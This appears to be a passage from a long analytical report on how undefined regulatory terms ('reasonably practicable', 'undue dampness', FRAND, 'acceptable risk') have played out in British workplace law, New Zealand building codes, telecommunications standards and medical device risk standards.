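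The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 brought the phrase "reasonably practicable" into general workplace law, and the older cases still guide its interpretation. The Act also created the Health and Safety Executive, a national inspectorate that can order improvements or stop dangerous work. The Executive publishes guidance on what it regards as reasonably practicable. If prosecutors show that an employer ignored a relevant approved code of practice, the Act requires the employer to show that it complied with the law in some other way. In 2001 the Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 is the limit of what is tolerable for workers, and that about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, employers still have to apply the weighing test.

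Over several decades, courts and inspectors supplied much of the content that the legislature had left out. It is hard to judge how well this worked. Deaths of employees at work in Britain have fallen by more than 80% since 1974, but mining and heavy industry have also shrunk, and nobody can test how a more precise law would have done over the same period. The approach has not convinced everyone, and European medical device rules removed a similar test.

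The burden of proof probably mattered as much as the phrase. In Edwards, the owner had to prove it had done enough. A company that must defend its reading of an undefined term before a judge has a reason to choose a cautious one. Under the EU's presumption of conformity, the burden falls on the authority, so the company can risk a more convenient reading.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand tried a similar approach in construction, with much worse results. The Building Act 1991 led to a performance-based building code, which took full effect in 1993 and replaced prescriptive rules with requirements for what a building had to achieve. For instance, outside walls had to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness" or damage. Builders could follow an officially accepted method or propose their own, and a local council or private certifier had to judge whether it complied.

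Many builders of the period put plaster-like cladding, with little room for water to drain, over untreated timber frames. Water got in behind the cladding and rotted the timber. *Regulating the Building Industry*, a chapter on the episode, reports a 2009 estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers that between 22,000 and 89,000 dwellings from the years 1992 to 2008 had such problems. For the consensus figure of 42,000, repairs and related costs came to NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices, or about NZ$270,000 per home. The total was roughly 6% of the country's annual output. Some other estimates were as high as NZ$33 billion.

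Owners bore much of the loss. When the estimate came out, the NZ Herald reported that owners had repaired only about 3,500 homes, while about 9,000 were already past the ten-year limit on legal liability. The government then offered a scheme in which it and the local council would each pay a quarter of the repair bill. A later NZ Herald report explained that uptake was lower than expected because owners tended to go to court, where they could seek the full cost.

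*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) questions the view in earlier reviews that the performance-based law itself was to blame, and there are good reasons to doubt that view. In a presentation on the lessons for building regulators, Hill notes that a 2003 revision of the national timber standard stopped allowing untreated timber in exterior walls. The earlier version, though fairly precise, had therefore permitted a dangerous material, which is the kind of loss that L represents in the inequality. Hill also reports that only the code's provisions on structure and fire have changed since 1991. If so, the reformers kept the open wording on moisture and changed the rules around it, including the timber standard and, in 2004, the Building Act.

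### What differed between the two cases

Failures were much easier to see in British mines than in New Zealand houses. When a mine roadway collapsed, everyone knew at once, and it was usually clear which duty the owner might have breached. But a leaking wall could look sound for years while the frame rotted behind it. The building code had a precise requirement that structural parts last at least 50 years, but no inspector could observe that in a new house. By the time the damage appeared, hundreds of builders might have copied the same design.

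The history of asbestos in Britain suggests that the visibility of harm matters within a single legal system too. Employers already had duties to limit dust, but asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and employers and regulators were slow to respond. Britain eventually banned the main types of asbestos between 1985 and 1999, instead of relying on each employer to decide what was reasonably practicable.

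The two countries also differed in who could interpret the undefined term. In Britain, a court could settle the meaning for every mine, and later a national inspectorate could apply it across industries. New Zealand had a central Building Industry Authority that could issue guidance and rule on disputes, but local bodies made the everyday decisions. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* identifies weak feedback from these bodies as part of the failure. An authority with full legal power to interpret "undue dampness" may still be of little use if nobody tells it which walls are rotting. The study also distinguishes risk, which people can assess in advance, from uncertainty about how a new system of building and regulation will turn out, and argues that this uncertainty needs its own process.

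Finally, British interpretations were public. Asquith's test appeared in the law reports, so mine owners who had no part in the Edwards case could learn from it, and inspectors later turned such judgments into guidance. When a New Zealand council approved an unfamiliar cladding system, other councils learned nothing about how it would perform, so each could repeat the same mistake in good faith. In terms of the inequality, councils kept spending effort on interpretation without getting better at it.

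Practice will plausibly improve under an undefined term when failures are visible, an authority can interpret the term, and interpretations are published. Two cases cannot establish that these three conditions are sufficient, or that each is always necessary. British mines and New Zealand houses also differed in other ways, including the materials and the pressure on builders to work quickly and cheaply. But the conditions do explain why similarly open wording led to a usable test in Britain and thousands of rotten houses in New Zealand.

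They also suggest that there are remedies other than precise rules. *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, a thesis on the New Zealand system, finds that "new institutions did not evolve" after the change of regime, but it rejects a return to the traditional ones because they are inherently conservative and would hold back innovation. It calls for institutions that pool technical knowledge and can decide whether to allow a new technology when no test can fully predict its performance. Such a body would sometimes approve a product that later fails, so it would also need a way to learn of failures quickly and warn the product's other users.

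## Optional features and licence terms in telecommunications standards

Telecommunications standards have contained open technical and commercial wording for long enough to show its effects. Optional features can leave two conforming products unable to communicate, and companies promise to license their patents on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms without saying what a fair price is. Engineers have often dealt with incompatible options within a few years, but courts still disagree about fair royalties more than thirty years after ETSI adopted the phrase.

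### Rival designs in one standard

In the late 1970s, ISO and other standards bodies began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a family of standards meant to let computers from any maker communicate. According to *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013), OSI would have taken the place of the Internet as we know it if everything had gone to plan.

The participants disagreed about how far to trust the network. Telephone companies planned to sell networks that delivered data reliably, which would leave the computers at each end with little to do. Many computer makers wanted the computers to detect and repair errors. The committee responsible for OSI's transport protocol, which carries data from one computer to another, satisfied both groups by defining five "classes" of the protocol, numbered 0 to 4. Class 0 relied entirely on the network, while class 4 could recover from lost, damaged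 or reordered data.

To conform, a product had to support class 0 or class 2, and it could add other classes under certain conditions. When one computer called another, it proposed a class, and the other could accept it or pick a permitted alternative. A call between a product that supported only class 0 and one that supported only class 2 failed because they had no class in common, even though both conformed to the standard.

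OSI had similar choices elsewhere, and each one multiplied the number of possible combinations. If a family of standards offers two incompatible options at each of five points, there are 32 conforming designs, and two makers who choose at random have a 1 in 32 chance of matching at every point.

Crawford (2021) describes OSI as a network stack that "failed to gain significant real-world adoption". Incompatible options were part of the reason, but OSI was also complicated, and its rival TCP/IP, the set of protocols the Internet uses, was already running on working networks.

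*Difficulties implementing standards* (Egyedi and Dahanayake, 2003) examines why implementations of the same standard turn out incompatible, with OSI as one of its cases. The others are UML, a notation for software designs, and SGML and XML, two related languages for marking up documents. Egyedi and Dahanayake found very diverse causes, including errors, ambiguities, inconsistencies and parallel options in the standards, as well as functional deviations. Parallel options are the most clearly deliberate of these, while errors are accidental and ambiguities can be either. The two researchers concluded that committees should give higher priority to whether people can implement a standard.

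Egyedi returned to the question in *Standard-compliant, but incompatible?!* (2007), which draws on three case studies and a debate among experts. It concludes that some of the dilemmas are hard to resolve, but that standards developers could address many of the causes.

### Getting products to connect

The simplest fix is a profile that specifies which options to use. Governments that wanted to buy OSI equipment wrote their own profiles. The US profile, GOSIP, generally required class 4 over a network that handles each packet separately, whereas many European networks set up a connection before sending any data. An American agency could expect its GOSIP products to work together, but they could still fail to connect to a European system that followed a different profile. A profile settles the choice only for those who adopt it, and the same limit applies to sector profiles meant to make AI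 standards more specific.

XML was a more successful simplification. Its designers took SGML, which had many optional features, and kept a much smaller subset. One of their stated goals was to have as few optional features as possible, ideally none.

Conformance test suites address a different problem, which is that two engineers can read the same requirement differently. Under the method developed for OSI, a manufacturer first fills in a form listing the options its product supports. A tester then sends the product a series of messages and compares each response with the one the standard requires. Whoever writes such a test has to decide what counts as a pass, and so tends to discover any ambiguous clause that nobody has noticed before.

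Two products can pass every test and still fail to work together, because they support different options or because the tests did not cover something. ETSI therefore also runs interoperability events, called Plugtests, where engineers from competing companies connect their products. When a connection fails, the engineers from both companies can find out whether a product or the standard is at fault, and report problems with the standard's text to the committee.

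Wi-Fi combined these repairs with a label that shoppers could recognise. The engineering association IEEE published the first Wi-Fi standard in 1997, and it had the same defect as OSI. It allowed two radio methods and one infrared method, and devices using different methods could not communicate. In 1999 manufacturers formed a trade group, now called the Wi-Fi Alliance, which backed a faster version of one radio method. In 2000, about three years after the first standard, the group began testing products from different makers together and letting those that passed carry the Wi-Fi logo.

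A certification body can also demand more than compatibility. Since 2006 the Wi-Fi Alliance has required newly certified devices to support WPA2, a stronger form of encryption. Without this rule, two devices with weaker encryption would still have connected, and few customers would have complained.

### Security faults that no failed call reveals

Mobile phone standards show what can happen when a product works but is not secure. The specifications come from 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies that includes ETSI. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) examines 5G AKA, a procedure by which a phone and a network verify each other's identity and agree on a secret key. 3GPP specifies a second procedure for the same purpose and deliberately lets the subscriber's home operator choose between them. This choice causes no compatibility problem because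 phones have to support both.

Basin and colleagues had to read 722 pages across four documents to work out what 5G AKA was supposed to achieve. They translated the informal security goals into mathematical statements and built a model of the procedure in Tamarin, a program that searches for any sequence of events, including interference by an attacker, that would violate a goal. Tamarin could not handle the model unaided, so the researchers spent several person-months writing strategies to guide its proofs. According to *It Takes a Village* (2025), which looks back on the project, they also consulted some of the experts who helped write the standard.

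They found that the stated goals were too weak. The standard did not require the phone and the local network to agree on the secret key, although establishing that key is the main purpose of the procedure. It also left confirmation of the key to whatever procedure came next and did not clearly require the phone to wait for that confirmation.

Even some of the stated goals failed unless the link between the local network and the home operator had a property the standard did not mention. Without it, a network could associate a key with the wrong subscriber, and an operator might bill the wrong person. A change made in March 2018, three months before the final version, introduced this weakness. Its apparent purpose was a good one, to withhold a subscriber's identity from the local network until the phone had proved it was there. Basin and colleagues proposed either stating the missing assumption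 or making a small change to one message. They also thought networks probably needed the property for other reasons, such as reliability, so real networks may have been safer than the standard required.

A formal analysis examines only one procedure in depth. In *CellularLint*, Rahman, Karim and Bertino (2024) searched more widely for passages that contradict each other. They divided four documents, the main signalling and security specifications for 4G and 5G, into short segments. Comparing every segment with every other would have meant checking about 19 million pairs, so they kept only the 4,422 pairs whose wording was similar enough to suggest a common subject but not almost identical.

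Three language models then voted on whether each pair was consistent. The researchers had trained them on mobile specifications, 570,000 general English sentence pairs, and 450 pairs from the specifications with expert-checked labels. The models flagged 186 pairs as inconsistent. The researchers spent about six hours checking these by hand and discarded 29 whose apparent conflict disappeared in a wider context. That left 157 pairs, 91 from 4G and 66 from 5G.

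The paper's abstract reports "157 inconsistencies with 82.67% accuracy". The percentage is the share of labelled pairs that the combined models classified correctly, not the share of the 157 that are genuine. The 157 may not all be separate faults, since one passage can appear in several pairs, and the researchers also counted pairs in which one passage merely omitted a relevant detail that the other included.

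Rahman and colleagues examined three open-source implementations and tested 17 commercial devices to see whether the conflicts mattered. In one case, one passage required phones to protect all signalling messages after a certain point, while another listed exceptions. Four of the 17 devices accepted unprotected messages they should have rejected. In another case, all the open-source implementations behaved insecurely, but none of the commercial devices did. Inconsistent text can lead to insecure products, but manufacturers often arrive at the safe reading anyway.

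Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for situations that the text does not settle. They treat a specification as a set of rules for what a device should do when it is in a particular state and receives a particular message. A "gap" is a situation that no rule covers, and a "fork" is one where the text allows two or more incompatible responses. Their tool, SpecLens, asks a language model narrow questions about each procedure and uses ordinary software to work out whether the possible responses would differ in practice.

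They applied it to 36 procedures in six mobile network protocols. One model produced 197 findings. Comparing the code of two open-source implementations confirmed 40 of them, and two experts both accepted 145 of the remaining 157. Of those 145, 105 were forks and 40 were gaps, so the usual problem was loose text rather than missing text. In separate tests using findings from three models, the two implementations behaved differently in 60 cases. For example, when a network asks a base station to close a data session that is no longer active, one implementation ignores the request and the other disconnects the phone completely. In 16 of the 60 cases, the difference appeared only during a later operation.

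Dang and colleagues cannot say how many faults SpecLens missed, because nobody has a complete list. They tested only open-source software, so commercial equipment may differ less. But their method is cheap, at 8 to 38 US cents per finding, whereas Basin and colleagues needed months for one procedure. A committee could run such a tool before publishing a standard. If the tool found a fork and the committee left it in the text, the committee could not claim to have been unaware of it.

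The study also shows that deliberate freedom is hard to distinguish from mistakes. When Dang and colleagues gave two of the strongest available models whole specifications without the narrow questions, the models reported 530 problems, of which only 244 were genuine. In another 185, the models misclassified freedom that the standard grants on purpose as a failure to specify. In one of these cases, the quoted clause explicitly left the decision to the operator. Explicit permission is good evidence that an option is deliberate. Without it, the text alone rarely shows whether the drafters meant to leave a choice, and SpecLens does not make that distinction.

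Some ambiguities can remain in a standard for decades because they do little harm. Dang and colleagues also tested servers for the Domain Name System, which translates website names into numerical addresses. After an update with three changes, two servers increased a version number by one and another increased it by three, both of which the standard permits.

### A promise without a price

Many companies own patents on inventions that a phone must use to follow the 5G standard. These are called standard-essential patents. An owner could refuse to license one, or wait until manufacturers had built factories and then demand a very high royalty. Standards bodies therefore ask owners to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

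*The History of the ETSI IPR Policy*, by Pocknell and Djavaherian, traces the wording of these licence terms to US competition cases of the 1940s and 1950s, in which courts ordered companies that had abused their patents to license them to all applicants at a reasonable royalty. The American standards body ANSI adopted similar language in 1959 and 1970, and other bodies followed. The courts could also settle disputes about the price, but the standards bodies that borrowed the wording had no power to do so. *Coffee & Standards* (Rudin, 2026), a guide by a Microsoft lawyer, says that when clauses spread between organisations, their context does not spread with them.

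ETSI's members tried to agree on more specific terms. The draft policy in ETSI's *Intellectual Property Policy and Procedures* (1991) would have obliged patent owners to state, on request, the highest royalty they would demand for a proposed standard. Another clause would have kept the total royalty on a product below a level that "unreasonably hinders" licensees from entering the market, but that phrase was not defined.

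Because of "major disagreement" among the members, ETSI's director set aside the part of the draft that contained the clause on total royalties. He proposed an interim policy that omitted that part and would expire at the end of 1994. The members were to use their best efforts to agree by then on a permanent policy that addressed royalty rates.

ETSI approved a detailed intellectual property policy in March 1993. *The truth about the creation of the ETSI IPR policy* (Schindler, 2024) summarises the recollections of Ruud Peters, a former Philips executive who sat on ETSI's patent committee. By his account, the policy made members license their essential patents unless they had excluded specific ones early on. It also set maximum cumulative royalties, guaranteed licensees terms as good as anyone else's, and sent disputes to binding arbitration. Peters says that network operators, who wanted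 cheap equipment, had proposed most of it. Motorola, Philips, AT&T and Apple objected, and a trade association of computer makers complained to the European Commission that the policy broke competition law.

ETSI never put the policy into practice. In November 1994 it adopted a much shorter one, and clause 6.1 of that policy is still the core of ETSI's rules. When ETSI learns of an essential patent, its director asks the owner to promise in writing, within three months, that it is prepared to grant licences on FRAND terms. The clause lists what a licence must allow, such as making and selling equipment, but gives no method for calculating the royalty.

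This is unusually good evidence of strategic ambiguity. Members approved more precise text, then dropped it after companies that stood to lose from it objected. But the vagueness also had other causes. In 1992 the Commission had said it was "not feasible or appropriate to be more specific" about fairness, because fairness depended on the circumstances of each negotiation. Competition law also makes it risky for rivals to discuss prices, and ETSI now tells committee chairs not to allow it. Patents are also hard to price before anyone knows how well the standard will sell.

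Both sides now use the deleted text as evidence. Haas and Mossoff (2023) note that the 1993 policy prohibited injunctions, which are court orders to stop selling a product, and argue that the 1994 policy therefore allows them. Pocknell and Djavaherian answer the general charge of vagueness by arguing that the drafters discussed many of today's disputes and wanted, for example, to prevent royalties from piling up and to make licences available to every company that sought one. Peters remembers no intention to require patent owners to license component makers. Both histories warrant some caution, because Schindler's article appears on the website of Sisvel, a patent licensing company, and Pocknell and Djavaherian reach conclusions that mostly favour licensees.

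ETSI has declined to settle the argument. Its legal director, Fröhlich (2007), told a conference that ETSI took no part in legal or commercial discussions about licences. In slides published by 3GPP, a review group listed FRAND as outside its mandate, though of interest to members. ETSI (2018) announced that it "does not take any position regarding the correct interpretation" of its policy.

Defenders of the short policy argue, plausibly, that it let engineers finish standards without first fighting over royalties. Europe had about six million mobile subscribers at the end of 1992 and 430 million in 2015, so leaving the price unresolved did not stop the industry from growing. Nobody can tell whether it would have grown faster or slower under the 1993 policy.

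### How courts supplied a price

Schindler cites a figure that around 75% of lawsuits over standard-essential patents involve patents declared to ETSI. This partly reflects the value of the mobile phone market and partly how little ETSI's policy specifies. Rudin notes that there is "surprisingly little case law on the patent policy terms themselves", and that most disputes that reach court concern royalty rates and the mechanics of licensing.

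In Huawei v ZTE (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered when a patent owner that has made a FRAND promise would abuse a dominant market position by seeking an injunction. The owner must first notify the company using its patent of the infringement. If the company says it wants a licence, the owner must make a specific written offer that states the royalty and how the owner calculated it. The company must respond promptly and in good faith, and if it rejects the offer, it must make a FRAND counter-offer. If the owner rejects that too, the company must provide security for payment while it keeps using the patent. The judgment clarified the negotiating procedure, but national courts still had to decide whether an offer was fair.

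In Unwired Planet v Huawei (2017), the High Court in London calculated an actual rate. Courts generally use one of two methods. They can look at what other companies pay for similar patents, or they can estimate a reasonable total royalty for the whole standard and give each owner a share:

royalty rate = total royalty × owner's share of the essential patents

If the total royalty is 8% of a phone's price and a company owns 1% of the relevant patents, its rate is 0.08%. The formula is less objective than it looks because the parties can argue about the total, which patents are really essential, and whether some are worth more than others.

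The judge relied mainly on comparable licences and used the formula as a check. Unwired Planet had acquired its patents from Ericsson, so he estimated a rate of 0.80% for Ericsson's 4G patents and multiplied it by 7.69%, the relative strength of Unwired Planet's portfolio. This gave a benchmark of about 0.062% of the price of a 4G phone.

The UK Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2020, confirming that an English court can set the terms of a worldwide licence and ban sales in the UK if the manufacturer refuses it. Huawei had argued that "non-discriminatory" entitled it to terms as good as those Unwired Planet had given Samsung. The court rejected this reading, partly because ETSI had considered a clause of that kind in the 1990s and its members had deleted it.

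Later in 2017, a US court in TCL v Ericsson set a rate of 0.45% on US sales for the same Ericsson 4G portfolio. On a $200 phone, that is 90 cents, compared with $1.60 at the London court's rate. An appeal court set the US decision aside in 2019 because Ericsson had been entitled to a jury.

Even courts in the same country can value the same licence very differently. In Optis v Apple, the High Court in London awarded a lump sum of $56.43 million in 2023 for a worldwide licence. In 2025 the Court of Appeal raised it to $502 million, almost nine times as much, before interest. What patent owners ask for and what courts award can differ even more. In Microsoft v Motorola (2013), Motorola had asked for 2.25% of the product price for its Wi-Fi patents, or $4.50 on a $200 games console. A US judge set the royalty at about 3.5 cents per console and considered anything from 0.8 to 19.5 cents reasonable.

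Chinese courts have also claimed the power to set worldwide licence rates. Companies therefore have good reason to sue first in the country whose courts they expect to favour them, which makes it harder for any one court's method to become generally accepted.

The European Commission proposed a regulation in 2023 to make royalties more predictable. It would have created a register of essential patents, with checks on samples of them, and required the parties to try conciliation before most lawsuits. Experts would have given non-binding opinions on the total royalty for a standard and on FRAND terms for individual licences. Many manufacturers supported the proposal, but patent owners opposed it, as they had opposed ETSI's 1993 policy. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, and the European Parliament voted that November to challenge the withdrawal in court.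 At the start of 2026, the EU therefore still had no statutory method for setting a FRAND royalty.

### Why compatibility came sooner

Incompatibility between products hurts both makers. If two firms' phones cannot call each other and each firm loses €50 million in sales as a result, any fix that costs each firm less than that benefits both, even if one has to give up its preferred design. Now suppose a manufacturer that sells €10 billion worth of phones a year argues with a patent owner over whether the royalty should be 0.5% or 1%. The difference is also €50 million a year, but whatever one side gains, the other loses. An expert can help them choose a rate, but no rate is best for both.

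A failed connection is also much easier to establish than an unfair price. Two engineers can repeat a failed call and see which message caused the failure. Companies usually keep their licences confidential, so a manufacturer may not know what its competitors pay until a court orders disclosure, and published judgments often omit the figures. Visible failures, a single authority willing to interpret the phrase, and published interpretations all helped British courts and inspectors give "reasonably practicable" a usable meaning. FRAND lacked the first two and had the third only in part.

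Security faults fall somewhere between the two. Operators, phone makers and customers mostly want the same thing, as they do with compatibility, and the fix can be as small as one extra field in a message. But a phone with a security fault still makes calls, so someone has to look for the fault before anyone has a reason to fix it.

If ETSI had kept the duty to state a maximum royalty rate, manufacturers could have compared prices before a standard locked them in, and a committee might have chosen a cheaper technology. But manufacturers would still have had to argue about whether the stated maximum was fair.

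## Acceptable risk in medical device standards

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, requires manufacturers to reduce risks to patients to an "acceptable" level. It does not define "acceptable" and lets manufacturers decide what that level is. The European Commission objected in 2010, and manufacturers, auditors and officials spent the next decade arguing about how far a company must go to make a device safer.

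### From hazard to residual risk

A joint group of ISO and IEC experts wrote ISO 14971. The first full edition appeared in 2000, followed by new editions in 2007 and 2019. The standard covers products as different as sterile dressings and X-ray machines, so it sets out a risk management process rather than design rules.

The process depends on a few defined terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as electricity. A hazardous situation is one in which people are exposed to the hazard, such as when a live wire is within reach. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

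Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), a reprint of ISO's own 2020 guidance, works through the example of an insulated wire under a device's cover. There is a 1% chance that the insulation cracks. Three further events each have a 10% chance: the insulation falls off, the user turns the device on, and the user removes the cover. The probability of the hazardous situation is therefore

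P₁ = 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000

Once the wire is exposed, there is a 10% chance that the user touches it and feels a shock, a 1% chance of a burn and a 0.1% chance of death. Multiplying each chance by P₁ gives a 1 in a million chance of a shock, 1 in 10 million of a burn and 1 in 100 million of death.

This calculation assumes that the four events are independent. If damaged insulation makes the device malfunction, users may open the cover to see what is wrong. If half of them open it, instead of a tenth, each of these risks is five times higher.

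van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, divides the process into six steps:

1. The manufacturer writes a plan, which includes its risk acceptability criteria, the rules by which it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.
2. It identifies hazards and hazardous situations, estimates the risks and compares them with the criteria.
3. It controls any risk that fails. Safer design comes first, then protective measures such as covers and alarms, and finally warnings and instructions. The risk that remains is the residual risk. If it is still unacceptable and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the device's benefits outweigh it. Otherwise it must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.
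4. It considers all the residual risks together, since many small risks can add up to a large one.
5. It checks before the device goes on sale that it has carried out the plan.
6. It collects information about the device in use and reopens the analysis if necessary.

ISO lists software failure among the risks whose probability is difficult to estimate. When manufacturers have no usable estimate, it advises them to judge such risks by severity alone.

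### Why the drafters set no level

The drafters explained why the standard sets no universal level of acceptable risk in an annex, which ISO (2003) first published as an amendment. Manufacturers, regulators and health care providers had recognised that "absolute safety" was not achievable, so some risk had to be acceptable. Standards Malaysia's *Medical devices* (2009), a reprint of the 2007 international edition, describes "significant debate" over how much. The drafters considered a single level meaningless for such a wide variety of devices and situations, and local laws, customs and values a better guide to what is acceptable in each part of the world.

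The first reason rules out a single number, but not a separate level for each kind of product. Standards committees do set some of these levels for medical devices. For example, one product standard limits the electric current that may leak from a device, and another specifies how accurately an injector must deliver a dose. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer that meets such a standard can presume that the risk it covers is acceptable unless there is evidence to the contrary. The undefined term therefore matters most for new kinds of device, which have no product standard yet.

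The second reason supports letting each country decide what risk is acceptable, but the 2007 edition gives that decision to the manufacturer, which may sell the same device under the same criteria in fifty countries.

The first edition defined risk evaluation by reference to the "current values of society", a phrase that might have limited the manufacturer's choice. The drafters also deleted this phrase in 2007, partly because it was imprecise, and added requirements for the manufacturer's own policy on acceptable risk.

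The drafters clearly left "acceptable" undefined on purpose. The annex does not record whether anyone proposed numerical limits and was overruled, so it cannot show whether rival interests had much influence on that decision. The 2019 edition of ISO's *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* requires "objective criteria" but still sets no levels of acceptable risk. ISO confirmed that edition in March 2025, and the European AI risk standard reuses the approach.

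### How a boundary changes the verdict

Many manufacturers set their criteria for acceptable risk with a risk matrix, a grid of probability against severity. Suppose a company called Cedar makes a pump that delivers drugs into a vein. Cedar takes its probability bands from ISO's guidance but decides for itself which combinations of probability and severity are acceptable.

| Probability of harm per use | Minor injury | Injury needing treatment | Permanent injury | Death |
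|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 1,000 or more) | No | No | No | No |
| Probable (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | No | No | No | No |
| Occasional (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 100,000) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Improbable (below 1 in a million) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cedar's engineers estimate that 2 in 100,000 uses will end in an overdose that needs treatment. That rate counts as "occasional", which makes the risk unacceptable, so Cedar has to look for ways to reduce it.

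Suppose Cedar had set the boundary between "remote" and "occasional" at 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. The same risk would then be "remote" and therefore acceptable. If hospitals use the pumps five million times a year, about 100 patients a year would need treatment for an overdose under either matrix. But under the second, Cedar's criteria would no longer require it to do anything about these overdoses.

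Cedar could get the same result without moving the boundary. If four separate faults each cause an overdose in 5 of every million uses, Cedar can record them as four "remote" risks, each acceptable. It could do this in good faith, because van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers to assess different hazardous situations separately. The review of overall residual risk should take the combined risk into account, but Cedar also sets the criteria for that review.

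ISO's guidance also lets manufacturers choose the unit of probability, such as per use, per device or per hour. If a hospital uses each pump 1,000 times a year, a risk of 2 in 100,000 per use is about 2% per pump per year, which counts as "frequent" unless Cedar adjusts its bands.

As a safeguard, manufacturers should set their criteria before they begin the analysis, and ISO asks them in its guidance to justify the matrix they use. Van Vroonhoven stresses that a risk chart is not enough by itself, because the criteria must also take account of regulations and relevant standards. An auditor can therefore ask Cedar why it chose 3 in 100,000, but has no number to compare it with unless another standard or a law gives a limit.

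### The manufacturers' case

Manufacturers have good reasons for wanting to set the criteria themselves. They usually know more than anyone else about how their device can fail, and the right trade-off depends on what the device does for patients. ISO gives the example of cochlear implants, which have to work inside the body for decades. Nobody can test a new component for that long before selling it, so the manufacturer has to weigh an uncertain risk of failure against the benefit of hearing.

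Making a device safer can also make it too expensive. ISO gives the example of a defibrillator in which the manufacturer duplicates every critical component. Suppose a town with €200,000 can buy either 100 ordinary defibrillators at €2,000 each or 50 with duplicated parts at €4,000 each. Each machine would save 0.1 lives a year if it always worked, but the ordinary ones fail in 1% of emergencies and those with duplicated parts almost never do. The ordinary machines would save 9.9 lives a year and the safer ones about 5.

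These arguments show that a sensible threshold depends on the device and its price, but not that the manufacturer should have the final say. A company that saves money by accepting more risk has a conflict of interest, and the defibrillator calculation is only as reliable as the company's figures for costs and failures. A regulator could make the same calculation if it had the data.

### "As far as possible"

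EU law seemed to require more than the standard did. The Medical Devices Directive of 1993 required manufacturers to "eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible". A non-binding annex to ISO 14971 suggested that they could reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". This approach, known as ALARP, allows a company to consider cost and is similar to the test in British workplace law.

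The two coexisted for years. In October 2010 a regular review of the standard ended with a broad majority in favour of keeping it. A month later the Commission formally objected to the use of several harmonised standards, including this one, according to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014).

In 2012, CEN published a new European edition that left the international requirements unchanged but rewrote the Z annexes, which match a harmonised standard's clauses to EU law. SIST's *Medical devices* (2012), the Slovenian version of this edition, lists seven "content deviations" between the standard and the directive.

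| Subject | ISO 14971:2007 | The directive, according to the 2012 annex |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may ignore them | It must reduce them and weigh them against the benefit |
| Acceptability | The manufacturer seems free to set the threshold | It must reduce and weigh all risks before applying any threshold |
| When to stop | ALARP, which includes cost | As far as possible, regardless of cost |
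| Benefit-risk analysis | Needed only if a risk fails the criteria | Always needed, for each risk and for all of them together |
| Control measures | One type may be enough | All types, unless more would not improve safety |
| First control measure | "Inherent safety by design", with no explanation | Safe design and safe construction |
| Information for users | Can reduce risk | Does not reduce the remaining risk any further |

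The Z annexes also state that complying with the standard alone does not fully satisfy any of the directive's essential requirements. A company that relied on its own threshold could therefore no longer count on the presumption of conformity. Even so, the annexes report that authorities strongly recommended the standard because, in their experience, it improved compliance with the law.

### What the notified bodies demanded

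Notified bodies had to turn these seven points into questions for manufacturers. The notified body LRQA told its clients which of their earlier interpretations they might need to reassess. TEAM-NB, the notified bodies' European association, announced in its *Position Paper EN ISO 14971:2012* (2013) what its members would ask at upcoming audits. Manufacturers would have to show that they had reduced risks "as much as possible", carried out a benefit-risk analysis for every risk and checked that their warnings worked. They would also need a plan for older devices they still sold.

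Manufacturers objected that "as far as possible" gave them no stopping point, since an engineer can nearly always add another safeguard. The Commission's reading also excluded economic considerations, but manufacturers pointed to a recital in the directive under which "reducing" risk should be interpreted in the light of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection.

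In October 2014 a working group of notified bodies and industry proposed a compromise that set several "end-points" at which a manufacturer could stop reducing a risk. The preferred end-point was compliance with a harmonised standard for that type of device. If none existed, the manufacturer could use other recognised standards or, failing those, its own criteria based on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. It could also stop if further measures would not improve safety. A notified body chaired the group, but 12 of its 18 members came from manufacturers or their trade associations.

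The compromise made the audit questions easier. In 2013 auditors planned to ask whether manufacturers had reduced risks as much as possible, but in 2014 they would ask whether manufacturers had reduced them "to an acceptable level in the sense of this guidance paper". Instead of asking for a benefit-risk analysis for every risk, they would ask for one for each risk that failed the manufacturer's criteria, plus one for all the risks together. The group also advised manufacturers to treat a risk as acceptable if it was unlikely to cause death or a serious deterioration in health, but did not say how unlikely.

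End-points based on published standards were an improvement because an auditor can check them. But when no such standard existed, the manufacturer again chose its own threshold, a practice the 2012 annex had tried to prevent. The Commission never accepted the paper.

### A new law and a new edition

The EU replaced the directive with the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. The regulation has applied since May 2021, with longer deadlines for many existing devices. Section 2 of its Annex I defines the disputed phrase, reducing risks "as far as possible", as reducing them as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio.

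The definition repeats the phrase it is meant to explain, but it does limit how far a manufacturer must reduce risk. For example, a surgical tool that cuts tissue with an electric current would cause fewer burns at lower power, but the manufacturer does not have to lower the power so far that the tool no longer cuts. The definition doesn't mention cost, so a company cannot refuse a safeguard merely because it would reduce profits.

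The defibrillator with duplicated parts is a harder case. The safer machine has a better ratio of benefit to risk for the patient who receives the shock, so a literal reading requires the duplication whatever it costs. The answer changes if the ratio also covers people who would have no defibrillator nearby because of the added cost. This broader reading is possible because the regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes effects on public health. ISO's guidance also treats cost as relevant when it affects the availability of treatment.

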